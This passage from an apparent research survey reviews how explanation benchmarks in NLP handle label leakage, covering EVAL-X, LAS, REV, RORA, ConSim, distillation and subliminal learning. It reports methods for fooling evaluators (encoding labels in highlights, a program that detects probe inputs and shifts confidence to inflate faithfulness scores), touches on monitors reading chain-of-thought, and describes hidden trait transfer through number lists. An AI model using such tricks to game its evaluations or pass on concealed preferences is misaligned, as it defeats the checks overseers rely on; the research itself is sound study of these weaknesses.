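Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to fool EVAL-X with explanations that contain nothing about the model except its decision. They say that an explanation encodes the prediction if its maker uses the predicted label and has no other access to the model. This is close to the definition of a restatement. Puli and colleagues later defined encoding differently.

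The method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews. When the model labels a new review positive or negative, the method highlights the words in it that are most typical of reviews with that label. Any two models that give a review the same label therefore get the same highlighting.

The model was right on 92.5% of the reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as caught if accuracy with EVAL-X was more than 10% lower:

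| Highlighted words | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X caught the highlighting at one and five words but not at ten or more. At ten words the highlighting passed only narrowly, and that result depends on the cutoff and varied by about five points between versions of the evaluator. The 100-word result is much harder to dismiss.

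Anyone with access to the evaluator can do better still by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. To work without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose words by majority vote. With 100 words, this reached 91.0%.

These results are consistent with the proof that EVAL-X gives its best score only to explanations that don't encode. The proof concerns the probabilities that an ideal evaluator gives to each label, while Hsia and colleagues measured how often a trained evaluator's answer was correct. In the coin example, a reader who sees only that the highlighted coin is 1 should answer 1, and will be right 90% of the time. Seeing all three coins wouldn't improve that. Judged by accuracy, the encoding explanation therefore gets the best possible score, even though the coin's value alone justifies only 70%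 confidence.

A trained evaluator can also be wrong about the probabilities. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the evaluator treats two meaningless inputs as certain signs of opposite labels. An explanation that points to one or the other then gets a perfect score.

EVAL-X has a more basic problem. It measures whether the highlighted words are evidence for the label, and words typical of positive reviews usually are, whether or not the model used them.

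Hsia and colleagues also artificially improved the two common faithfulness scores that test the model on only the highlighted words or on the text without them. They added a program that detects these incomplete texts and changes the model's confidence to improve the scores. With attention-based highlighting of film reviews, the score based on removing the highlighted words rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The decisions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same, so a student would have learned as much from them as before.

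### Attributions for a chosen class

Common attribution methods can leak a label even without a trained selector. SHAP, LIME and several others explain one class at a time, giving high scores to words that favor the class and low scores to words that count against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that includes "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to the hospital. An explanation for "will return" that leaves out "denies" might make the chance appear to be 80%.

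If the method receives the true label, the highlighted features can predict that label better than the entire input does. They can't do this on average if the method receives the model's predicted label instead, because the input already determines that prediction. But they can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases.

The researchers tested seven such methods on heart recordings, images of the retina and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods, when given the true label, produced selections that predicted it better than the full input did. Some of this advantage could have come from errors in the evaluator. To judge how much, the researchers used two methods that take the probabilities of all classes into account and provably can't leak the true label on average. Selections from those two methods had a smaller advantage over the full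 input, which suggests that leakage caused most of the advantage seen with the other methods.

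## Written explanations scored against a restatement

A written rationale can give away the decision without any code. Suppose the teacher has to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explains its decision with "A girl is not a boy." Someone who sees only that explanation, and neither of the two sentences, can guess that the decision was "contradicts". *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) points out that the grammar alone is a strong clue on this task, because "A is a B" tends to go with "follows" and "A is not a B" with "contradicts".

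Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding explanations at test time. In three other measures, the student reads the rationale for the item it has to predict, but the scoring is meant to give the rationale no credit for restating the model's decision.

### Sorting rationales by what they give away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed the earliest of the three in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. At the time, researchers mostly judged written rationales by how closely their wording matched explanations written by people. Hase and colleagues object that this can reward a rationale that doesn't explain what the model did. If the right answer is A and the model chose B, a rationale for A will look more human than a rationale for B.

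Their student is T5, a language model from Google. It predicts each of the teacher's decisions three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. The three results are s(x, e), s(x) and s(e), each 1 if the student matches the teacher and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the explanation on one item is s(x, e) − s(x), which can be −1, 0 or 1.

An explanation counts as leaking if s(e) = 1, meaning that the student can get the decision from the explanation alone. With n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking explanations, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is

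LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × Σ [s(x, e) − s(x)], over items with s(e) = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × Σ [s(x, e) − s(x)], over items with s(e) = 1

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

The two groups count equally, whatever their sizes, so that the larger one doesn't dominate.

One question in their data asks what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and offers "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks, and it scores 1 because the student needed it to get the teacher's answer. When another question asked when people buy more products, the teacher answered "economic boom", but the human explanation was "being able to use", one of the other options. This explanation doesn't leak, and it scores −1 because it misled a student who would otherwise have been right.

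Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, a collection for the sentence task. A good reason usually points to its conclusion. "The critic finds the acting poor and the story slow" reveals a negative verdict, but it also gives some information about how the teacher reached it. A rule against leakage would exclude nearly all human explanations, so they try to measure what else an explanation contributes.

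They compared human explanations with those of four T5-based models. Two of the models wrote an explanation to fit a particular answer, and two wrote one without knowing the answer. In the table, LAS is in percentage points with its 95% margin, and accuracy is how often the student matched the teacher when it had both the input and the explanation:

| Source of explanations | LAS, sentence task | Accuracy | LAS, commonsense questions | Accuracy |
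|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| Separate writer, fitted to each answer | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |
| Single model, fitted to its answer | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 100.0% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Separate writer, answer unknown | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| Single model, answer unknown | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |

On the commonsense questions, the single model that fitted its explanations to its answers gave the student its highest accuracy, but its adjusted score was about zero. Hase and colleagues conclude that the best method performs about as well as people.

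### One item in a thousand

Pruthi and colleagues object that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because n₀ is then zero. They also say that the score would be high if all but one leaked, and that they don't see how averaging the groups solves the problem.

To test this, suppose that a teacher explains 1,000 decisions and that 999 of the explanations simply state the verdict. The student matches the teacher 80% of the time unaided and 100% of the time when it can read the verdict, so LAS₁ is about 0.20. The only non-leaking explanation determines LAS₀:

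| Effect of the one non-leaking explanation | LAS |
|---|---|
| It misleads the student (−1) | (0.20 − 1) / 2 = −0.40 |
| It changes nothing (0) | (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10 |
| It corrects the student (1) | (0.20 + 1) / 2 = 0.60 |

The score is therefore high in only one of the three cases, and that case requires an item the student would have got wrong without help. But the objection is essentially right, because whether the explanations look harmful, slightly useful or excellent depends on one item in a thousand.

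Real data can come close to this. If 97% of the human explanations for the sentence task leak, the other 3% count for half of the score. On a second set of about 9,800 sentence pairs, the single model that fitted explanations to its answers scored 2.7, with a margin of ±8.6. Hase and colleagues note that the margins widen when the non-leaking group is very small.

The grouping is also unreliable. With three possible answers, a student given an uninformative explanation still guesses right about a third of the time, and the explanation then counts as leaking. Explanations that do leak are often misclassified too. When three of the researchers took the student's role on 600 items, they could infer the decision from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

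Sorting also leaves the benefit of the verdict in the score. Within the leaking group, a student with the explanation is still compared with a student who has none, so the 999 bare verdicts in the example still score the full 0.20. A fairer comparison would be with a student who has been told only the verdict, but that student is already right every time, so no explanation could improve on it. As long as the student has to predict the decision that the explanation is about, a good reason cannot score higher on accuracy than a restatement.

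Hase and colleagues ran into a version of this when they trained teachers to write more useful explanations. One of their training methods used the reward

r = α × p(decision | x, e) − (1 − α) × p(decision | e)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's decision, and the second term penalizes leakage. They set α to 0.8. A bare verdict that makes the student certain then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An explanation that says nothing earns 0.8p − 0.07, where p is the student's unaided probability and there are three options. Stating the verdict is therefore better than saying nothing unless p is above 0.83. A similar method cut leakage for one teacher on the commonsense questions from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of the four changes in LAS that it brought was statistically significant.

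The score also depends on the student. Human explanations for the sentence task scored 4.3 with T5 and −1.1 ± 2.7 with RoBERTa-Large, another language model. Retraining with different random seeds usually did not change the ranking of the methods, but one score moved from −15.8 to −4.7.

### What raters rewarded

Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation leaked, with a regression coefficient of 0.21 on the commonsense questions and 0.27 on the sentence task (p < 0.001 for both). The student's accuracy with both input and explanation was a weaker predictor and was significant only on the sentence task.

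The instructions told raters to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the question or the answer. But the example of a good explanation in the same instructions only combined the question with the answer. The question was how you could have fun by yourself with no one around, the chosen answer was "friend's house", and the explanation was "friend's house is where you can have fun by yourself".

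The raters' preference is partly reasonable, however, because the non-leaking group contains explanations that contradict the answer or support a different one, which raters were instructed to mark down too. The difference was also modest. On the commonsense questions, leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and non-leaking ones 2.44.

### The vacuous rationale

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) directly compares written explanations with a restatement. It defines a vacuous rationale as a sentence that combines the input and the label into a statement without giving a reason for choosing that label. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For the sentence task, an example is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

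A rationale should then earn credit only for what it adds to this sentence. Let Y be the label, R the rationale and B the vacuous rationale. The obvious measure is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; R | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

This quantity is zero for every rationale if B reveals the label. An ideal reader of "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" who knows how the sentence was made has no uncertainty about the answer, so H(Y | B) = 0 and even a perfect explanation cannot reduce it. Chen and colleagues decide against Shannon's measure for a more practical reason, since nobody knows the true probabilities or has unlimited computing power.

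They use usable information, or V-information, instead, which measures uncertainty by the best predictor in a limited family V:

H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log f[b](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

Here f[b](y) is the probability that f assigns to the label y given b. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information would equal Shannon information if V contained every possible function.

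As with the encrypted messages, a reader with limited computing ability can benefit from a reworking of information it already has. Suppose a reader who can multiply but can't find factors has to decide whether 8,051 is prime. The note "8,051 = 83 × 97" adds no Shannon information, because the number already determines its factors, but it lets this reader confirm that 8,051 is not prime. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that monitor a language model by reading its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning can contain less Shannon information than the final output but more information that the monitor can use, because the model has already done some of the computation.

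To estimate the score, Chen and colleagues train two copies of a larger T5 model to produce the label. One, g′, reads only the vacuous rationale. The other, g, reads the real rationale as well. The score for one item is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5, and adding "cold slows the growth of mold" raises this to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing the evaluator can use, and a negative score means it lowers the label's probability.

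The measure works only if g′ has some difficulty identifying the verdict. Chen and colleagues ensured this for the sentence task by building vacuous rationales from templates such as "premise implies hypothesis", then paraphrasing them with another model so that the evaluators couldn't learn the templates.

### How well the comparison works

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with better human explanations, vacuous rationales scored low on REV, as they should by construction. They scored high on LAS and on Rationale Quality, a related measure by Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues that does not adjust for leakage.

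Chen and colleagues then asked crowdworkers whether the rationales for 230 answers justified those answers and, if so, how much they added beyond the question and answer. The workers ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as REV did, while the other two measures swapped the bottom two sources. The test did not include vacuous rationales, because the workers had learned to recognize them during training.

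The human explanations in e-SNLI had an average REV score of only 0.08, compared with 0.79 for those in ECQA, because most of them follow a pattern such as "A implies B". In CoS-E, a model's explanations of the correct answers scored 0.41 and the human ones scored 0.24.

Individual scores are less convincing. Asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, a model answered "get tired" and explained that this is likely after a day of housework "if you are getting tired". This garbled restatement scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations in the same dataset. An explanation of why old pictures are in the attic, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept", scored 0.34.

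Chen and colleagues also scored sentences from a knowledge base that contained the answer but didn't explain it. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same answers. But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car near your house, close to the human explanation's 0.48. Repeating the answer seems to raise the score somewhat, probably because the repetition helps the evaluator pick the answer out of the vacuous sentence.

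Another problem is that estimates of average usable information can be negative. In theory the average can't be, because a predictor could ignore a rationale that didn't help, but trained models don't always do this. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) estimated the usable information of rationales in seven datasets. The estimate was −0.222 for a sentiment dataset, 0.178 for school mathematics problems, and within 0.005 of zero for the other five. A negative average reflects a failure of the evaluator rather than a property of the rationales. The same paper found a correlation of 0.895 between usable information and the length of the rationales. Most of that correlation comes from the sentiment and mathematics datasets, since the other five values are almost the same, but long rationales could still be scoring well because of their length.

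### Training an evaluator to ignore the verdict

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, take a different approach. They think of a rationale R as a leaking part R_L and a remainder, and want to measure only what the remainder adds to the question X:

score = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

The two parts are hard to separate in ordinary language. In "A girl is not a boy", the word "not" gives away the verdict but is also essential to the reason. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't delete anything. They train the evaluator to disregard the leaking words, as follows:

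1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so it relies on giveaway words. Integrated gradients then show which words it relied on most across the dataset.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" appears in one version of the data and "The answer is False" in another, while the rest of the rationale mostly stays the same.
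3. The evaluator trains on all versions together, always with the original label as its target. The rewritten words now point to the wrong label as readily as to the right one. A penalty also pushes the evaluator toward a way of predicting that works equally well on every version.

The final score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model that sees only the question.

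Blanking out the leaking words would have been simpler, but the blanks can also leak information. In English, a verb's tense and a gap before it can reveal that the missing word was a negation, and models in pilot experiments learned to exploit these clues.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared these facts with three altered explanations:

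| Measure | Facts | Facts plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer joined | "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a stronger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without the three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

RORA gives the first two columns similar scores and the last two much lower ones, as a good measure should. Without RORA's three steps, the score for the bare verdict is 0.673. This is close to 0.69, the information, in natural logarithms, in the answer to a true-or-false question with even odds. LAS is undefined for two of the four kinds of explanation because every explanation of those kinds leaks the answer, a problem Pruthi and colleagues had warned about.

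RORA's scores also matched human ratings better on explanations written by four language models. Crowdworkers and RORA both ranked GPT-4's explanations first, followed by those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. Across individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings was still weak at 0.36, but REV's was only 0.05.

RORA's advantage is less clear on the commonsense questions, which each have their own five options. RORA scored the human explanations from ECQA at 1.30 and the bare statement of the answer at 0.025, but it scored the sentence joining question and answer at 0.325. That is a quarter of the ECQA score and not far below the 0.398 for the human explanations from CoS-E. REV scored the joined sentence much lower relative to the ECQA explanations, at 0.013 against 0.284. A single list of giveaway words for a whole dataset works well when the words are "True"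 and "False", but it is harder to draw up when every question has different answers.

How much leakage RORA removes depends on how many words it flags and how strong its penalty is. Flagging more words brought the score of the joined sentence on StrategyQA down to about zero. Too strong a penalty pushed all scores toward zero, including those of real explanations.

Jiang and colleagues' main criticism of REV is that it requires a vacuous rationale that does not determine the label. Otherwise, H_V(Y | B) falls close to zero and there is nothing left to measure. Shannon's measure has the same problem, and REV has it whenever the evaluator is good enough to infer the label from the vacuous rationale. A stronger evaluator could therefore make REV less informative.

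The other criticism is that REV's evaluator isn't given the question. In one test, a "rationale" that just repeated the question scored 0.436, higher than the human explanations from ECQA. This is probably because a reader who has both "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the vacuous sentence can find the answer by comparing them, since "refrigerator" is the part missing from the question. RORA gives the question to both of its models, so repeating it doesn't raise the score.

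### The right answer or the teacher's decision

The three measures don't all have the same prediction target. The student in LAS learns from the teacher's decisions, including its mistakes. REV's evaluators learn from correct answers and human explanations, but can then score a rationale for any answer, right or wrong. RORA's target is the label in the dataset.

A high RORA score therefore means that a rationale is good evidence for the correct answer, no matter who wrote it. When Jiang and colleagues compared four language models, they gave each model a question with its answer and asked for a rationale, so the models weren't explaining their own decisions. In one case, GPT-3.5 rejected the answer it had to explain, which was that the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, two American baseball teams. The question was about the wall's length, but the model replied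 that no rationale was possible because the answer was not accurate.

REV can give a high score to a convincing rationale for a wrong answer, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. This is closer to an advantage when the goal is to predict the teacher, because a student can't work out the teacher's mistakes by solving the task.

Even LAS, which uses the teacher's decisions, only tests whether the student can predict the decision being explained. In the eight-digit example, "the answer is 1" and "bit 4 decided it" both let a student with the input predict that decision perfectly. Only the second would help the student with a new input, which LAS doesn't test. The proof about restatements concerns information about the teacher's rule, given the decision. REV and RORA instead measure information about the answer, which can be large even if any teacher giving that answer would have given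 the same rationale.

Sia and colleagues use the teacher's explanation to change the input, then check whether the teacher's new decision is consistent with that explanation. If the teacher accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" as a description of a photograph and its explanation is that the dog is an animal, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl." If it rejects a description and its explanation is that A is not B, replacing A with B should make it accept. This test has no student that could read a leaked verdict, and no separate evaluator whose replacement could change the score.

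The method needs an explanation that states a relation between two things, and the relation must still hold after substitution. In an example from Sia and colleagues, the description is "the boy is outside" and the explanation is "A tire swing is usually installed outside". A careless substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". They use a language model to avoid such results. They tested the method only on the sentence task, and Jiang and colleagues doubt that it would extend to most other tasks, because ordinary explanations are too complex to translate into logic.

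### Measures since 2025

Some newer measures don't correct for leakage at all. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, scores their reasoning by how much it raises the log probability that a larger model gives to the correct answer:

log P(y | x, reasoning) − log P(y | x)

The authors call this "Explainable Information Gain", but the formula subtracts nothing for stating the answer. Reasoning that ended with the answer could earn the maximum score without explaining anything.

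Others ask a language model whether the rationale contains anything new. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists the information in a rationale that differs in meaning from the hypothesis, and the rationale counts as informative if the list isn't empty. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), on detecting misinformation, has a model rate from 1 to 5 whether a rationale provides knowledge beyond the claim. Both tests should catch a plain restatement, but neither checks whether the new information had anything to do with the decision, so an irrelevant fact could pass.

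*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) faces the same difficulty in training. Its teacher models see a question with its correct solution and write explanations for a student model. A teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to the solution after reading the explanation, so repeating the solution would also raise the reward. A second term therefore rewards explanations that follow logically for a student that has only the question. A solution given without the reasoning that leads to it should score poorly on that term, because the question alone gives the student no reason to expect it.

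*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives one model's reasoning on a competition mathematics problem to a second model a little at a time. For problems the second model couldn't solve alone, the paper identifies the first step at which it succeeds, excluding cases where the correct answer has already appeared. In 494 such cases, the help came about equally from a general approach (235) and from partial results such as equations (234), with 25 mixed or unclear. The second model couldn't have copied the answer in these cases, but this too tests whether it can solve the problem, not whether it can predict the first model.

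A leaked answer can also lower a score. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies training in which only the teacher sees a hint. A quick way to estimate a hint's value is to put it in the model's own prompt and see whether the model does better. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, some hints ended with the action that completes the task, such as putting an object in its place. The model often tried that action first, before it had picked up the object, when it had no effect. When the hint was a numbered list of actions, the model followed it in order from step 1. In both cases the result depended on how the model copied from the hint rather than on how much the hint would teach a student who never saw it.

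## When naming the class does tell the student something

Explaining a teacher's decision with the word "surgeon" gives the student new information if the student has seen the decision only as a code such as "Class_0". The word adds nothing if the student can already see that the decision is "surgeon". Some recent experiments replace class names with such codes because training has already given language models used as students too much information about the task.

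### Surgeons under a code name

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, designed a test for explanations based on concepts. A concept is a pattern in the teacher's internal activity, which researchers usually describe with a few typical words. The test has three phases:

1. The student reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It reads examples with the teacher's decisions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
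3. It predicts the teacher's decisions on new examples without explanations.

When the student saw the real class names, explanations made no significant difference. GPT-4o-mini, the student in most of the experiments, seemed to classify the texts itself without using the concepts. The researchers therefore also ran the test with the names replaced by codes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A student that recognizes a surgeon's biography still has to work out which code means "surgeon". Explanations clearly helped in this version of the test.

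In their 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues checked what kind of help this was by adding a control called classes-as-concepts, which has one concept for each class, named after that class. The control explains "surgeon" by "surgeon" when the classes have their real names, but explains "Class_0" by "surgeon" when codes replace those names.

With real names, the control's average score differed from the score without explanations by 0.002, which was not significant. With codes, the control scored higher than all six genuine concept methods, beating the best of them, a sparse autoencoder, by 0.022. It also scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. That gap is partly due to the design, because in one of the three prompt formats, which contained no examples, a student without explanations could only guess.

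The codes were also hard to decipher because, as in earlier tests, the examples were chosen so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. Suppose that the classes are positive and negative film reviews. The teacher is right half the time whether Class_0 means "positive" or "negative", so the student can't work out the meaning by counting matches and needs subtler clues, such as which reviews are ambiguous. If an explanation names the classes, the student knows immediately what Class_0 means.

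### What the name adds, in bits

The teacher that copies one of eight digits shows what the student learns from a name. Suppose the experimenter prints the teacher's decisions as A and B, and the student doesn't know which letter means 1. The input 10110010 produces the decision A. If A means 1, the teacher copies position 1, 3, 4 or 7. If A means 0, it copies one of the other four. Without knowing what A means, the student can't rule out any of the eight positions.

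The explanation "the answer is 1" now rules out four of them. The table gives the student's remaining uncertainty about the position:

| What the student has | Decisions shown as digits | Decisions shown as letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The input and its decision | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The same, plus "the answer is 1" | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same, plus "bit 4 decided it" | 0 bits | 0 bits |

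Naming the class gives one bit of information to the student who sees letters, but that student then knows only as much as the one who saw digits from the start. The decision already contained that bit in a form the student who sees letters couldn't read.

More generally, let F be the teacher, M the code, D the examples with coded decisions, and E an explanation that names the classes. The information in E splits into two parts:

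I(F, M; E | D) = I(M; E | D) + I(F; E | D, M)

The second part is zero because a student who knows the code can already read every decision, which E only restates. All of the information therefore comes from learning the code, which the experimenters chose and which is unrelated to how the teacher decides.

In the real experiment, some tests used three professions, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. There are six ways to match three codes to three professions, so the matching holds at most log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information. Learning that Class_0 means "surgeon" leaves two possible matchings and provides 1.58 bits. Naming a second class provides the remaining bit.

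Genuine explanations can reveal the code too. The sparse autoencoder's concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which identify the class about as well as its name does. Poché and colleagues therefore doubt that removing class names from the explanations would solve the problem. A method's gain over no explanation could come entirely from revealing the code, so its score should at least be compared with that of classes-as-concepts, which none of the methods they tested exceeded.

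### Students who already know the task

When students see the real class names, they can sometimes predict the teacher without an explanation. Poché and colleagues gave students only the task description and the class names, with no examples, decisions or explanations, and simulation accuracy was still above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the teacher was wrong on half of the items, a student scoring 0.7 must have matched at least 40% of the teacher's errors, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

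On film reviews, students with only the class names judged the reviews themselves rather than predicting the teacher. They gave the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the teacher on only about half of the reviews.

Adding explanations changed little. For three of the four language models tested as students, concepts generally raised the score by one to three percentage points, while written rationales brought no reliable gain. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The quality of the concepts seemed to matter little. One method described "dentist" with words about teeth, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712 on the set of three medical professions.

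Telling the student to reproduce the classifier's output even when the student disagreed with it generally lowered the score. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the students' own knowledge was less useful.

These results don't prove that the students ignored the explanations, which may have contained little that was useful. All of the students also had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of what they read. Poché and colleagues recommend the following:

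- Include many of the teacher's errors in the test.
- Add a control that leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several language models as students, prefer the more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report how large the effects are as well as whether they are significant.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the student can't solve from prior knowledge.

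### Probabilities instead of a verdict

A teacher can also give more than its decision by stating the probability it assigns to each class, as in "This is a 3, with probability 0.90, but it might be an 8." Another teacher may also choose 3 but assign a different probability to 8. The statement therefore depends on more than the teacher's decision, so the proof about restatements doesn't apply.

Researchers call these probabilities soft labels. In knowledge distillation, a student network trains on a teacher's soft labels, often to produce a smaller model that works nearly as well. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) removed every 3 from the images used to train a student on handwritten digits. The student misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, and only 14 after the researchers corrected its overall bias against answering "3".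 It had learned which features of other digits resemble a 3 from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of those digits.

This result mixes knowledge about handwriting with knowledge about the teacher. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) separates the two by giving the teacher random labels to memorize, so the task itself has no pattern for a student to discover. In one experiment, the teacher memorized points in a plane, each randomly assigned to one of three classes. Students trained on 60% of the points and predicted the classes of the rest. They were right about 30% of the time with verdicts alone, close to chance, and about 50% of the time with soft labels. The teacher had memorized every label correctly, so these figures are also simulation accuracies.

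The effect was larger with GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on the soft labels for 80% of the sequences correctly predicted the classes of 65.2% of the rest, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Suppose a linear teacher computes a score w · x from d weights and answers "yes" if the score is positive. A verdict gives the student only the sign of the score. With the exact probability, the student can calculate the score itself, which gives an equation for the weights, and d independent equations determine all of them. In an experiment with 1,600 weights, the student predicted at least 99% of the unseen verdicts once it had scores for about 1,600 examples.

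The amount a real student can learn depends on the temperature τ, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

where z_k is the teacher's score for class k. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, which is the bare verdict again. A temperature of 10 gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which makes the less likely classes count for more in training. If the temperature is too high, the probabilities become nearly equal and the information disappears.

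Behrens and Zdeborová found that replacing the smallest probabilities with zeros lowered accuracy on unseen items, so even the classes to which the teacher gave the lowest probabilities were informative. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, on ordinary datasets, distillation helps more when the student agrees more with the teacher, although agreement never reaches 100%.

### Wording that depends on the teacher

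The clerk's coin toss between "we regret" and "we are sorry" was harmless because it had nothing to do with the committee. If the teacher writes the text itself, the wording may have something to do with the teacher.

Suppose one committee writes "we regret" in nine rejection letters out of ten, and another writes "we are sorry" in nine out of ten. If the two committees are equally likely to have written a letter, reading it gives the student 0.53 bits of information about which one did, even though the two phrases mean the same. This helps the student predict decisions on future applications if the student knows how the committees' admission rules differ.

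Alex Cloud and colleagues found a striking example of such a signal in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher, a language model, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
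4. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often answers "cat", although nothing in its training data mentions animals. The effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues used wolves, one student's rate of answering "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate was only 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction used during training.

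In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference transferred when the teacher and student came from the same base model but not when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for models with shared initialization (the same starting weights). As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Learning Through Noise*, one training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

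A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that the teacher's training changed the shared weights by a small step Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for some text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η JᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's step gives

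Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. The text can be about anything, provided that the teacher's training changed its outputs there. If the student started from other weights, it would have a different J, and the product could be negative. The theorem doesn't say how far the student moves, so it can't predict how strong the preference will become.

Later work suggests the condition is looser than it first appeared. Brockers and colleagues trained small student networks on a teacher's responses to images of pure noise. The students could learn to classify digits even if their inner layers started from different random weights, as long as their output layers were compatible with the teacher's.

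Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested language models that differed in controlled ways. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every student in a control group. The results for number lists from Pythia, a family of small language models, were:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
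|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

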